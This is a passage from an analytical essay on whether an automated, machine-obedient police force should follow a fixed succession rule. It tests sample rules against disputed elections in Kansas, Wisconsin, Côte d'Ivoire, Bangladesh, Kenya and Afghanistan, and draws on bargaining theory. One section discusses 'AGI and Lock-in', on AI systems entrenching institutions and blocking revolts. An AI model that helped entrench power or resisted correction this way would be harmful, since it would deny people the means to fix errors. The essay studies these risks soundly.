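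If the missing seal had decided the election, Everett would have gained one more year in office, because Massachusetts elected its governor annually. He could not have used that year to rewrite the constitution or choose the town clerks who sealed the returns, so voters could have corrected the mistake at the next election.

### A dozen houses in Kansas

An error in Kansas in 1857 could have lasted much longer. Kansas was a federal territory, and its settlers were fighting over whether to allow slavery. President James Buchanan, a Democrat, had appointed another Democrat, Robert Walker, as governor. In the October election for the territorial legislature, Free-State candidates, who opposed slavery, won more votes than the pro-slavery Democrats, even with every fraudulent return included. But the fraudulent returns were in districts where they would have swung enough seats to give the Democrats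 a majority in both houses.

The decisive return came from Oxford precinct. According to Cutler, in *History of the State of Kansas*, Oxford had no more than a dozen houses but reported 1,628 Democratic votes, enough to decide 11 seats. Walker and the territory's secretary, Frederick Stanton, threw out the whole return on 19 October. They found no sign that the election judges had taken their oath, and the paper they had received was not an original poll book. They also thought the clerks could not physically have recorded the 1,500 votes supposedly cast on the second day. Each vote listed 22 candidates, so the clerks would have had to write 33,000 names.

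The next day Judge Sterling Cato ordered Walker and Stanton to certify Oxford's 11 candidates. Walker refused. He offered to let Cato arrest him for contempt, and to lend Cato federal troops if he feared trouble over the arrest. Cato dropped the case.

Walker's legal position was shaky. The law required the secretary to examine the returns in the governor's presence and certify the leading candidates, as the New York Times' *Gov. Walker and the Administration* explained that November. Pro-slavery Democrats objected that no law let the two men look behind the returns for fraud, and that the legislature should judge such disputes. Foley calls Walker's disobedience lawless, but also a necessary step towards regular government in Kansas. An automated force built to carry out court orders would have seated Oxford's candidates.

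Those candidates' party could then have made its position very hard to undo. A convention at Lecompton was drafting a pro-slavery state constitution that same month. It let voters accept the constitution "with slavery" or "with no slavery", but not reject it. Even the second option protected the owners of people already enslaved in Kansas.

Free-State meetings responded by asking Stanton, who was acting governor after Walker left in November, to summon the new legislature. The Free-State party controlled that legislature only because of the decision on Oxford. Otherwise, the pro-slavery party would have held both the legislature and the convention, and its opponents would have had no official body in the territory through which to resist. A later convention in Kansas produced a Free-State constitution.

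### The last word in Côte d'Ivoire

Walker could stop the fraud because the false return had to pass through his office. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, the body with final legal authority over the election reversed the result.

President Laurent Gbagbo faced Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister, in a run-off on 28 November. On 2 December the electoral commission announced that Ouattara had won by 54.10 percent to 45.90. That evening the president of the Constitutional Council, Paul Yao N'Dré, declared the announcement void because the commission had missed a three-day limit. The next day the Council cancelled the votes of nine northern departments and proclaimed Gbagbo the winner by 51.45 percent to 48.55.

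*What Way Out of the Post-Election Imbroglio in Cote d'Ivoire?* (Zounmenou and Souaré, 2010) reports that the Council scrapped more than 400,000 votes from Ouattara's strongholds. N'Dré was an ally of Gbagbo, but the Council had the power to rule on election disputes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Violence feared as Ivory Coast election results are reversed* (2010).

The UN Security Council had asked the head of its mission, Choi Young-jin, to certify the election. In his *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round* (2010), Choi said he had examined all the tally sheets the mission had transported or received from the electoral commission. Ouattara would have won even if Choi had accepted every complaint from Gbagbo's side. Choi concluded that the Constitutional Council's decision had "no factual basis".

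The government may have helped cause the missed deadline. Choi blamed it partly on divisions within the commission, which grew worse after the security forces stepped up their "protection" of its headquarters on 30 November. Gbagbo had already dissolved the commission once that year, after accusing its president of trying to add 429,000 people to the voters' list. The Carter Center, which observed the election, recorded at least nine deaths in the protests that followed. If a government can slow down a count, it can help cause the delay that a friendly court then uses to void the result.

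The sample rule would have settled the dispute quickly in Gbagbo's favour. Two official bodies had named different winners, so under line 3 the machines would have obeyed whoever the highest court recognised. In election disputes, that court was the Council.

Instead, both men took the oath of office on 4 December. By 6 December, the UN refugee agency had registered about 22,000 Ivorians in Liberia, according to Security Council Report's *Côte d’Ivoire*. Fighting continued until April 2011, when forces opposed to Gbagbo captured him and Ouattara took power.

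Obedient machines might have spared the country this war, since Ouattara's supporters would have had little chance against them. But Gbagbo would have kept the presidency after losing the election, along with much of his influence over who administered the next one. Later presidents would also have learned that they could stay in power with a friendly Council and cancelled results in a few districts.

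### Capturing the trigger

Drafters can try to choose a trigger that politicians do not control. Bangladesh tried this in 1996, after a crisis over the fairness of its elections. *A Moderate Account of Constituent Power* (Mahtab, 2026) describes the resulting non-partisan caretaker government, which would take over at election time and help the Election Commission hold a fair vote. The constitution's first choice to lead it was the most recently retired chief justice. Neither party could appoint that person directly, and anyone could check who it was.

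But parliament could change when judges retired. In 2004 the governing coalition, led by the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), raised the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 65 to 67. Whatever the government's motive, this meant that K. M. Hasan would still be the most recently retired chief justice at the next election, and so first in line to run the country during it. The opposition Awami League considered him a BNP sympathiser and accused the government of choosing who would oversee the election.

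Hasan declined the post in October 2006, after violent protests. President Iajuddin Ahmed, whom the BNP had put in office, then took the job himself, and opponents complained that he had skipped other candidates on the constitution's list. The Awami League decided to boycott the election planned for January 2007. On 11 January Ahmed declared a state of emergency, and an army-backed caretaker government stayed in power for almost two years, although the constitution provided for about three months.

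An automated police force under the caretaker's command would have made the post even more valuable. It would also have weakened the protests that led Hasan to decline it.

Bangladesh's courts have since ruled both ways on the caretaker government system. I-CONnect's *Judicial Authority and Democratic Legitimacy* lists a 2004 ruling that upheld it and a 2011 ruling that struck it down, after which parliament abolished it. On 20 November 2025 the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously restored it. News On AIR's *Bangladesh’s SC Reinstates Non-party Caretaker Govt System For Conducting National Elections* (2025) reports that the ruling applies only from the 14th parliamentary election. So it did not cover the 13th, which an interim government held in February 2026 and the BNP won.

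In July 2026 the Appellate Division also upheld a ruling against the constitutional amendment that had abolished the caretaker government system, according to ConstitutionNet's *In Bangladesh, supreme court restores caretaker government system and referendum provision* (2026). The law minister said the same day that a caretaker government would run the next election (BSS's *Next parliamentary polls to be held under caretaker government* (2026)).

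But politicians have not agreed on how to choose its head. A parliamentary committee on constitutional changes was still preparing its recommendations on 3 December 2026, and the opposition was boycotting the committee, bdnews24.com reported in *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026).

### When discretion helps the usurper

Walker and Everett are favorable examples of discretion. Discretion can also help a governor who has lost an election ignore an honest court, as William Barstow of Wisconsin threatened to do in 1856.

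Barstow, a Democrat, ran for re-election in November 1855 against Coles Bashford, a Republican. The three state canvassers, all political friends of Barstow, declared him the winner by 36,355 votes to 36,198. *Dueling Governors* (Duros, Kamps and Slaight, 2021) describes a flurry of late returns that favoured Barstow. Bashford's lawyers alleged that returns from six counties were false, and Republicans said that some of the precincts did not exist.

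On 7 January 1856 militia companies escorted Barstow to his inauguration. The chief justice of the state supreme court had sworn in Bashford a few hours earlier, in another room of the same building. Some of the militia stayed in the capital, ready to fight for Barstow, while Bashford took his claim to court.

Barstow's lawyers first argued that judges had no authority over the head of another branch of government, and then that the canvassers' decision was final. The court rejected both arguments. Ranney's *The war of the governors* quotes Barstow's answer that he would repel any infringement of his powers "with all of the force vested in this department". He hoped President Franklin Pierce, a political ally, would send federal troops. Pierce did not, and Barstow gave up. The court then heard the evidence and awarded the office to Bashford, who took over without incident.

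Barstow could not have carried out his threat with a force bound to obey the court. Wisconsin would not have had to depend on Pierce's caution or find out whether the militia would fight. Foley sees a governor's defiance of a court over vote counting as normally alarming, and he presents Walker as an exception. If most officials who defy courts are more like Barstow, a rule that stops them all could do more good than harm, even if it occasionally stops someone like Walker.

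That is a good argument for a rule that follows courts, but not for every fixed rule. The four-line sample rule refers a dispute to the highest court only if two certificates name different people, and in Wisconsin only Barstow had a certificate. Unless the drafter had treated the court's judgment as a second certificate, the machines would have kept obeying Barstow after he lost, giving him the military support that Pierce refused to send.

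### Could a rule tell Walker from Barstow?

The table applies three simple rules to three disputes. The evidence strongly favours the Free-State candidates in Kansas, Bashford in Wisconsin and Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire.

| Rule | Kansas, 1857 | Wisconsin, 1856 | Côte d'Ivoire, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey whomever the officials in charge of the count declare elected | Free-State candidates | Barstow | Ouattara |
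| Obey whomever the court recognises | Oxford's candidates | Bashford | Gbagbo |
| Add up the local returns and reject none | Oxford's candidates | Barstow | Ouattara |

Each rule gives the wrong answer at least once. Specifying the highest court in the second rule would do little to fix it. Cato was sitting as a district judge, but the supreme court of Kansas Territory consisted of its three district judges, including him, so an appeal would have been a poor safeguard. The Ivorian Council was already the highest authority on election disputes.

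A more detailed rule could test for fraud by rejecting the returns of any precinct that reported more votes than it had adult residents. This would catch Oxford and precincts that did not exist, but forgers who knew the limit could stay below it and spread their votes over more precincts. Somebody would also have to keep the list of residents, and in Côte d'Ivoire the fight over the voters' list began long before the election. If the rule instead let officials reject any return they found suspicious, it would give them the power that the Ivorian Council abused.

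Another difference is that Walker acted against his own party, while Barstow acted for himself. Everett also decided against his own interest, which largely explains why his decision was convincing. A rule could let an official set aside a return or a court order only when doing so helps the other side. But that rule would have barred Ouattara from defying the Council, which he did in his own interest and with good reason. The machines would also have to determine which side an official was really on. Informed people disagreed about David Davis's loyalties in 1877, and Republicans misjudged Emerson Etheridge's in 1863.

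The two governors also treated the courts differently. Walker offered to submit to arrest, whereas Barstow threatened to use force. This is perhaps the most revealing difference, because Walker's offer put him at risk. But if a rule rewarded officials for submitting to arrest, a usurper could offer to submit to a judge certain to release him.

Someone who knows both stories can write a rule that separates Walker from Barstow, but it is harder to write one that still works after ambitious politicians have read it. People in 1857 could weigh the dozen houses, the 33,000 names, Walker's party and his offer to Cato together, and nobody had told the forgers in advance which of these would count.

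### Mistakes that last

Human institutions rarely preserve a mistake forever, partly because the people who profit from it die, quarrel or lose the support of their soldiers. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence could remove many of these limits. By this they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think people could use it to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

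They use "lock-in" to mean any event after which some important feature of the long-term future becomes much less uncertain, whether the feature is good or bad. This is broader than the enforcement of a flawed result.

A digital system can preserve a badly drafted succession rule as reliably as a good one, because it can keep several copies of its instructions and follow the majority if they differ. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of a particular error. With three copies, the chance that at least two have it is about 0.03 percent, and with five copies, the chance that at least three have it is about 0.001 percent. If the system also repairs damaged copies and stores them in different places, its instructions could survive almost anything short of a worldwide disaster or deliberate destruction.

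An institution also needs agents that keep carrying out its instructions. Human officials want other things, such as status and survival, and their views change. Finnveden and his co-authors think designers could eventually make AI systems more single-minded, test them in simulated crises, and reset them to earlier versions if their goals began to drift. They are less certain about this part of the argument, because a system that keeps learning might change its goals unexpectedly.

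The institution must also survive attempts to overthrow it. Many past governments fell because soldiers revolted or stood aside while others did, and loyal machines would do neither. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, aging limits dictators' rule less than other causes do, including the revolts that an automated force would prevent.

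These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. The longest time spans also assume an institution that dominates the whole world and AI systems that reliably pursue their designers' intended goals. An automated force in one country would still face foreign armies and could have faulty software, but a flawed succession rule would do serious damage even if it lasted only 30 years.

The flaw that let Jefferson and Burr tie caused no deadlock in the first three presidential elections, and a flaw in a hard-coded rule could stay hidden just as long. Human officials can improvise once a flaw appears, as John Quincy Adams did in 1839, but people may discover a flaw in the machines' rule only when the machines are already acting on it. By the time anyone can propose a repair, the person who benefited from the flaw will be in office and have a motive to block the repair.

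Finnveden and his co-authors want to keep some stability, since it might also protect basic rights and liberal democracy. They suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting. This model is attractive for most laws but harder to apply to a succession rule, because the flaw may lie in how the rule decides who won the vote.

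### Who could amend the rule?

Line 4 of the sample rule forbids changing the rule during a succession but does not specify who may change it at other times.

If the sitting president or an ordinary legislative majority could change the succession rule, they could do so before an election they expected to lose. Requiring a larger majority helps only if the government does not already have one. Bangladesh's governing coalition had the required two-thirds majority when the constitution was amended in 2004, and an Awami League government had one when parliament abolished the caretaker system in 2011.

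If nobody can amend the rule, its mistakes become permanent. In Bangladesh, the 2011 amendment inserted Article 7B, which put much of the constitution beyond amendment. The courts have since annulled that article, but Mahtab explains that the Appellate Division also declared the caretaker system a "basic feature" of the constitution and therefore immutable.

The outcome depends heavily on which parts of the caretaker system parliament cannot change. If those parts include the old method of choosing the caretaker, parliament cannot repair the weakness that caused so much trouble after 2004. If parliament may choose a new method, the governing majority can choose one that suits it. For this reason, The Daily Star's *The caretaker system can’t be left vulnerable to majority control* (2026) calls for constitutional safeguards on the selection.

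Delaying changes to the rule until after the next election could reduce the temptation to cheat, because legislators would find it harder to predict whom the changes would help. The delay would have to be long, though. In 2004 the next election was more than two years away, but the judges' ages were public, so anyone could work out when each would retire. But a longer delay would force the country to go through at least one more succession under a rule that everyone knew was faulty.

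The rule could instead expire every ten years unless the legislature renewed it, which would limit how long a mistake could last. But if the rule lapsed, the machines would probably answer to whoever controlled their command system, so that faction would have a reason to prevent renewal.

Whatever amendment procedure the drafter chose, the machines would have to recognise a valid amendment, which can be as hard as recognising the lawful president. In 1857 Kansas had two rival constitutions, one from Lecompton and one that Free-State settlers had drawn up at Topeka. In Bangladesh, politicians disagree over whether parliament may make the current reforms. Hossain (2026), in *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh’s Constitution*, asks whether the mandate belongs to the government, parliament or a reform council. The opposition cites a referendum in calling for a council. After the February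 election, opposition members took oaths to serve both in parliament and on a council, while BNP members took only the parliamentary oath.

An automated force needs repairs and security updates, and an engineer who can install an update may also be able to change the succession rule without any legal authority. The designers could require several institutions to approve any change. But an institution that had gained from a flaw in the rule could then refuse to approve the repair.

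Requiring rival parties to agree has the same strength and weakness. It would have stopped both the 2004 change in Bangladesh and the 2011 abolition, since the opposition objected each time, but it also lets a party that benefits from a mistake block its correction. *Vice-president post proposed to form caretaker government, Salahuddin says* (2026) describes a proposal before Bangladesh's committee for the speaker of a new upper house to lead the caretaker government. The ruling party and the opposition would both have to consent to the choice of speaker. Each party could then prevent the other from capturing the post, but could also keep it empty until it got something in return.

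## Would a fixed rule close off negotiated settlements?

Rival claimants to an office can bargain, much as a party does when it keeps a post empty until it gets something in return. They may agree on who governs and on what terms because both prefer a deal to a fight. But a claimant has little reason to offer terms if an automated force will obey that claimant at a set time whatever happens in the talks.

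### The price of not fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon studied when rivals make a deal and when they fight. War is costly, so two governments should be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off than fighting, yet wars still happen. In his simplest example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31. But if each feels certain to win, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

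The same reasoning applies to a disputed presidency. Let the office be worth 1. Suppose side 1 believes that it would prevail with probability p₁ if the dispute came to force, and that the conflict would cost it c₁. It will accept any share of at least p₁ − c₁. Side 2 will accept any share of at least p₂ − c₂. A deal exists if these two minimum shares add up to no more than 1, or in other words if

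p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ c₁ + c₂

The left side of the formula measures the rivals' combined overconfidence, since their true chances of winning cannot add up to more than 1. The right side is their total losses from conflict. When these losses are large, even overconfident rivals can reach an agreement. A share of the presidency might mean seats in the cabinet, a say over policy, or a promise of an early election.

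An automated force could make conflict much cheaper for its commanders, who would lose machines instead of soldiers. The table shows what could follow.

| Situation | Each side's belief that it would win | Cost to each | Least each will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forces | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | A deal exists, with 0.2 to spare |
| Automated force, unclear rule | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.55 | No deal exists |
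| Automated force, rule certain to favour side 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 and nothing | Side 1 can take everything |

When the rule is certain to favour side 1, side 1 need not give up anything to avoid a fight, even though giving up as much as 0.05 would leave it no worse off than fighting. Side 2 would lose 0.05 by fighting and gain nothing, so its threat to fight is not credible.

A fixed rule is bad for negotiated settlements but good for peace. Fearon argues that fully rational rivals with the same information should agree about their chances. Rivals disagree in practice because each side has private knowledge of its own strength and determination, and can get better terms by exaggerating them. If both sides can read in a public rule whom the automated forces will obey, they have much less to exaggerate.

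An obedient automated force with an unclear succession rule is more dangerous than human troops or an automated force with a clear rule. Had such a force existed in Louisiana in 1876, lawyers for both parties could have assured their clients that the machines would accept their governor's certificate. Each side would have expected to win easily and had little reason to compromise.

### What the model leaves out

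The model covers a single contest, but political parties expect to compete again. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that losers accept defeat largely because it preserves their chance of winning later. If each side values its chance at the next election at 0.4 and would lose that chance by fighting, it can accept 0.4 less today. With human forces, either side could then give up the whole office and be no worse off than if it had fought. With the cheap automated force and the unclear rule, each side's minimum would fall from 0.55 to 0.15, so a deal would be possible again.

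But this works only if the loser expects the next election to be fair. If the winner will command the machines and also influence the officials who operate the rule's triggers, the next election may be worth little to the loser. Lock-in would then make settlements harder to reach, in addition to making mistakes harder to correct.

Leaders may also dislike staking everything on one gamble. Fearon shows that if both sides are averse to risk, both will prefer some agreement to fighting, even if fighting itself would harm neither of them, as long as they agree on each side's chance of winning. So two claimants who each thought they had an even chance of controlling the machines might still prefer to share power.

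But a presidency is harder to divide than $100. Fearon says that in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody thought of letting the two candidates take turns as king. He still doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, because rivals can pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to divide construction contracts.

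Powell (2006) replies that apparent indivisibility is a problem of commitment. Rivals could agree to draw lots, for instance, but each would have to trust the other to respect the result. An automated force could enforce the draw and stop the loser from backing out, if its designers let it recognise an agreement between the claimants.

The model also has only two players. It includes the value of a settlement to the people who negotiate it but leaves out the harm to others, which was great in 1877.

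### The bargain of 1877

In mid-February 1877 the Electoral Commission awarded Louisiana to Hayes, and Democrats could see that he was going to win. Some House Democrats began to delay the count with adjournments and a filibuster, in which a minority uses procedure to prevent a vote. They raised objections, which hardly anyone took seriously, to electors from Vermont and Wisconsin. If the delay lasted until Grant's term ended on 4 March, the country would have no president.

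Southern Democrats used the delay to seek concessions from politicians close to Hayes. According to the Miller Center's *Down to the final days*, they wanted the removal of the troops protecting the last Republican state governments in the South, a federal subsidy for the Texas & Pacific Railroad, and cabinet posts for Southerners who had been Whigs before the Civil War. They hinted that such appointments might draw white Southerners to the Republican Party. Hayes's representatives insisted that the troops would leave only when the South respected the civil and voting rights of Black and white Republicans.

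The Democratic Speaker of the House, Samuel Randall, finally ruled the filibusterers out of order, and Congress completed the count in the early hours of 2 March. Hayes later appointed a Tennessee Democrat, David Key, as postmaster general, and stopped using federal troops to protect the Republican governments in Louisiana and South Carolina.

Historians disagree about whether the talks decided anything. C. Vann Woodward gave the classic account in *Reunion and Reaction* (1951), which describes secret meetings at Wormley's Hotel in Washington. He thought business interests, especially the railroads, had brought the two sides together. In his account, Southern Democrats abandoned the filibuster in return for the removal of the troops, a cabinet post, the railroad, help for Southern industry, and freedom to deal with Black people without Northern interference. Nobody has found a written agreement,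 which Woodward attributed to the secrecy of the talks.

Allan Peskin answered him in *Was There a Compromise of 1877?* (1973), arguing that Republicans never delivered three of the five items. The railroad subsidy and the industrial aid never came, and Republicans kept trying to regulate race relations in the South until at least 1890, when a bill to protect voting rights failed. Hayes did deliver the other two, but he had supported "home rule" for the South before the election, and a president who had won so narrowly might well have given a cabinet post to the other party anyway. Peskin also gave Northern Democrats, such as Randall of Pennsylvania, more credit than Southern ones for ending the filibuster.

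Michael Les Benedict, writing in the *Journal of Southern History* in 1980, accepted that there had been an informal agreement but doubted that it was needed. Legislators filibuster when they expect to lose a vote, so the filibuster here, which went against the wishes of the Democratic leaders, suggests that a majority of the House was already willing to finish the count.

Peskin's tally of broken promises is weaker evidence than it looks, because politicians can make a bargain and then break it. Benedict's point is harder to answer. The Miller Center adds that the Southern negotiators had little or no control over the filibustering members, and doubts that Hayes's friends offered anything beyond what he had already promised when he accepted the nomination. The talks probably reassured some Southern Democrats and made it easier for them to give in, but they probably did not decide who became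 president.

The Electoral Commission Act, an earlier agreement, mattered more. The Miller Center calls it the only important compromise of the dispute. Democrats and Republicans passed it in January, when each side thought it might win before the Commission but neither could be sure. Hayes disliked the Act at first but came to see that it would strengthen the legitimacy of whoever won.

A hard-coded rule would probably have prevented that agreement. If an automated force had been bound to follow the governors' certificates, Democrats would have known from 6 December that Oregon's certificate gave them the presidency, and they would have had no reason to risk losing it before a commission. If the force had been bound to follow the state canvasses instead, Republicans would have had no reason to take that risk.

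The filibuster would also have lost most of its leverage. Under the sample rule, if Congress had declared no winner by noon on 4 March, the machines would have obeyed Ferry, who was next in line as president of the Senate. Ferry, like Hayes, was a Republican, so Democrats could not have frightened Republicans by threatening to leave the country without a president.

### The people outside the talks

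The settlement harmed Black Southerners most, and they had no part in the talks. Many had risked their jobs or their lives to vote in 1876. Once Washington stopped protecting the last Republican governments in the South, white Democrats took control of them. By 1905 the Southern states had effectively taken the vote from most Black citizens.

Hayes openly opposed the idea of "a white man's government", and his representatives asked for guarantees of civil and voting rights. But these guarantees had a commitment problem of the kind that Fearon describes. Southern Democrats had strong reason to promise respect for Black voters while federal protection lasted, and very little reason to keep the promise once Hayes had given up the main means of enforcing it.

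The bargain was not solely to blame for the loss, though. Hayes had favoured home rule before anyone disputed the election, and Tilden, as a Democrat who owed his support in the South to white voters, would very probably have ended federal protection at least as quickly. A fixed rule that named either man would not have saved Black Southerners' rights. Still, the talks show how easily two parties can agree when the harm falls on somebody else. In the terms of the model, Hayes's side could give up something that many of its own leaders valued very little but that mattered a great deal to several million people who had no part in the talks.

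The deal also had some value because it brought peace between the parties. The historian Gregory Downs wrote in 2012 that many Americans feared the "Mexicanization" of their politics, meaning a cycle in which each side used force to settle elections. Some Democrats talked of armed units marching on Washington, but President Grant tightened security and nobody marched. However, Black Republicans in the South had faced political violence for years, and the settlement did not stop it.

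### Kenya, where nobody could know who had won

Kenya's 2008 settlement more plausibly saved lives. President Mwai Kibaki faced Raila Odinga in the 27 December 2007 election. The Electoral Commission of Kenya declared Kibaki the winner on 30 December, and he took the oath that evening. Violence broke out in several parts of the country amid claims that the commission had rigged the result, and it continued for many weeks. *Kenya inquiry urges voting reform* reports that more than 1,500 people died and 600,000 had to leave their homes.

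A panel of African mediators led by Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, brokered an accord in February 2008. *Electoral Mismanagement and Post-Election Violence in Kenya* describes how the accord led to a grand coalition of the declared winner and the opposition. Kibaki remained president and Odinga became prime minister. The new government then appointed two inquiries, one into the election and one into the violence.

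The South African judge Johann Kriegler led the Independent Review Commission's inquiry into the election. After six months, it found that the election had been "so materially defective" that neither it nor anyone else could establish a true result, according to the Daily Nation's *Kriegler’s verdict on elections*. The problems began before the vote, with dead people on the voters' register, according to *When 1,2 Million Dead People Were Registered to Vote in Kenya!*, a press release from the human rights federation FIDH. The release also quotes the inquiry's description of the results as "irretrievably polluted".

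Agina and Omanga (2008) reported in *The Standard* that Kriegler gave the two rivals the same verdict in person, telling them that even a new tally would not have shown which of them had won. "The decision to work together was the best for this country," he said.

Both men had reason to welcome this. A government in which both served had appointed the inquiry, and a finding that either man had lost would have embarrassed him and perhaps broken up the coalition. Some Kenyans thought the inquiry had not tried hard enough. Kenyans for Peace, Truth and Justice, a coalition of civil society groups, complained in Pambazuka News' *Truths missed and tasks dodged* that the inquiry lacked a research design that could establish where and why the counting had gone wrong. A better study might have revealed more about the fraud, but it could not have recovered a reliable total from a bad register and bad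 returns, so the inquiry's main conclusion is probably right.

Under the sample rule, this would have been an easy case. Only Kibaki had an official certificate, so the machines would have obeyed him from 30 December. This might have saved lives, because Odinga's supporters would have known that protest could not change the result, and the machines could have guarded the places where people were attacking their neighbours. But that depends on what Kibaki ordered the machines to do. He would also have had much less reason to share power if his police could neither tire nor change sides. Odinga's supporters would then have lived under Kibaki for five years, though nobody could show that he had won the election.

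The accord also helped to improve the rules. It committed both parties to constitutional reform, and in 2010 Kenyans adopted a new constitution that created a Supreme Court to hear disputes over presidential elections. A settlement is worth more if it repairs the failed procedure as well as dividing up offices.

### Afghanistan, where the dispute came back

Afghanistan's 2014 election shows how a settlement can make the next dispute more likely. Preliminary results from the June presidential run-off put Ashraf Ghani ahead of Abdullah Abdullah, who alleged massive fraud. US Secretary of State John Kerry persuaded both men to accept a UN-supervised audit of every ballot box. The audit took weeks, and the two men still did not agree on who had won.

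Ghani and Abdullah signed an agreement in September to form a government of national unity, with Ghani as president and Abdullah in a new post called chief executive. The electoral commission named Ghani the winner the same day but did not announce the vote totals with the result. Although the commission had just carried out one of the most thorough checks of a national election anywhere, the two men still formed the government through negotiation.

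The deal avoided an open split between two armed political camps. It also promised a grand assembly to consider making Abdullah's post that of a prime minister, but the assembly never met. After the next election, in 2019, both men claimed victory again and held rival inaugurations on the same day in March 2020. Two months later they reached another power-sharing deal, which put Abdullah in charge of peace negotiations with the Taliban. His complaints may well have been sincere, since both elections had serious problems. But any Afghan politician could see that a losing candidate who refused to concede might gain high office.

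### Manufactured ambiguity

If doubt about a result gets the loser a share of power, losers have a reason to create doubt. Suppose a candidate has clearly lost and will get nothing by conceding. The candidate could challenge thousands of ballots, pressure an official to withhold a certificate, or bring crowds into the streets. Count the whole office as worth 1, and suppose the attempt uses resources worth 0.05 and has one chance in four of making the result look uncertain. If an uncertain result gets the candidate 0.4 of the office in negotiations, the expected gain is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the candidate has reason to try. If the forces instead follow a rule to obey the certified winner regardless of the doubt, the same attempt gains nothing and loses the candidate 0.05.

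A fixed rule has an advantage over negotiated settlements that can't be seen in any single case. A settlement may be the best way out of a particular crisis and still be a bad policy, because it can teach others that disputing a succession wins concessions. The resulting harm often falls on people in another country or on voters in a later election.

Mehler and Tull (2005) make this argument about civil wars in Africa in *The hidden costs of power-sharing*. They observe that Western governments had come to favour deals that gave rebels a share of the state in return for peace. They hypothesise that such deals encourage other ambitious politicians to start rebellions. In *The Local Arena of Power Sharing*, they later counted 19 peace accords signed in Africa between 1999 and 2008, of which 18 included some form of power-sharing.

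Some of their examples fit the hypothesis closely. The 1999 Lusaka accord promised talks on a new political order in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with equal status for all participants. The largest rebel movement then began to splinter, and leaders of the new factions expected to take part in the talks too. In Chad, the rebel leader Moïse Ketté obtained the rank of minister, left, and founded another rebel movement. In Côte d'Ivoire, the northern rebels who took up arms in 2002 won concessions that a peaceful opposition party had sought without success.

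Mehler and Tull present their argument as a hypothesis, and their evidence, though suggestive, cannot show how many rebellions there would have been without the deals. They also write about insurgents rather than election losers, and the difference matters because a candidate who almost won has a large following whether or not anybody rewards it. But one of their examples comes close to an election dispute. During Togo's presidential election in 2005, the chairman of the African Union called the rivals together to discuss a unity government before officials had announced the results. If mediators offer candidates a share of power before anyone knows who has won, the candidates have less reason to care about winning.

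Mehler and Tull think that outsiders would entrench autocrats if they always backed the government in office. They would rather make it harder to get a seat at the negotiations, for example by excluding armed groups that commit serious abuses against civilians. An automated force that obeyed every certified winner would come close to the policy they reject, at least in countries where the government controls certification.

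### How often losers dispute results, and why

Losers dispute elections quite often. Hernandez-Huerta (2015), in *Post-Election Disputes in Democracies*, reports that they disputed 21 percent of democratic presidential elections held since the wave of democratisation that began in the mid-1970s. Chernykh (2024), in *The Dilemma of Compliance*, reports that parties challenged the results of more than 25 percent of elections between 2012 and 2022. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2024* reports that, over about four years to 2024, a loser publicly rejected the outcome of one in five national elections, and one in five faced a court challenge.

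These figures include many trivial disputes. International IDEA's *Disputed Elections Methodology* explains that its researchers counted a refusal to concede by any losing candidate or party, however minor. They did not count protests or violence. Very few of these elections can have been as close as Florida's in 2000 or as badly run as Kenya's in 2007. Successions with no clear lawful winner are therefore rare, even though disputes are common. A system that opened negotiations over power whenever a loser objected would do so in roughly one election in five, usually for no good reason.

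Hernandez-Huerta tested whether losers dispute elections in order to bargain, using data on how runners-up behaved after 180 presidential elections in democracies between 1974 and 2012. Runners-up whose parties were in a weak negotiating position in the legislature were more likely to reject the result, even after controlling for the quality of the election and the margin of victory. If losers were only responding to fraud, their parties' strength in the legislature should have made little difference.

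Hernandez-Huerta then looked for the same pattern within Mexico, using the 74 elections for state governor since the country became a democracy and interviews with 21 runners-up. The interviews help because statistics alone cannot show candidates' motives. The results fit the idea that losers often dispute an election to get something other than the office, though a party with few seats might also distrust elections more because its rivals run the institutions that oversee them.

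This is good evidence for the fear of manufactured ambiguity, and suggests a remedy besides a fixed rule. Losers with enough seats to influence policy have less need to attack the result. A country that gave the opposition committee chairs and a real say over budgets might face fewer disputes, whether or not its automated forces had a fixed succession rule.

False or exaggerated claims can do harm even when they win no concessions. *Public Distrust in Disputed Elections* (Hernández-Huerta and Cantú, 2022) found in survey data from Latin America that a candidate's refusal to accept defeat makes voters on the losing side distrust the election even more. A fixed rule would not stop candidates from making such claims, though it might make the claims less likely to win concessions.

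Chernykh's research supports another part of the case for fixed rules. It covers more than 300 parties in 270 elections in 22 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. In Coty-Fattal's interview *Q&A with Svitlana Chernykh* (2024), she explains that parties were more likely to reject a result by extra-legal means, such as street protests, after a change to the election rules. Parties outside the government were also more likely to reject results. A rule that stays the same for decades would remove the first of these causes. But governments that rewrite election rules shortly before a vote may also cheat in other ways, and the cheating could explain part of the effect.

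Sulots (2024), in *Presidential Election Concessions*, describes research by Anne Meng on 638 presidential elections in 107 countries between 1980 and 2020. There were fewer protests and less violence when losers explicitly admitted defeat. Meng cautioned that the concession may not be the cause, since fair elections probably produce both concessions and calm. The abstract of a later version, also called *Presidential Election Concessions*, adds that a concession may harm democracy if the election was not free and fair. A rule that forces the loser to give way may also harm democracy after such an election.

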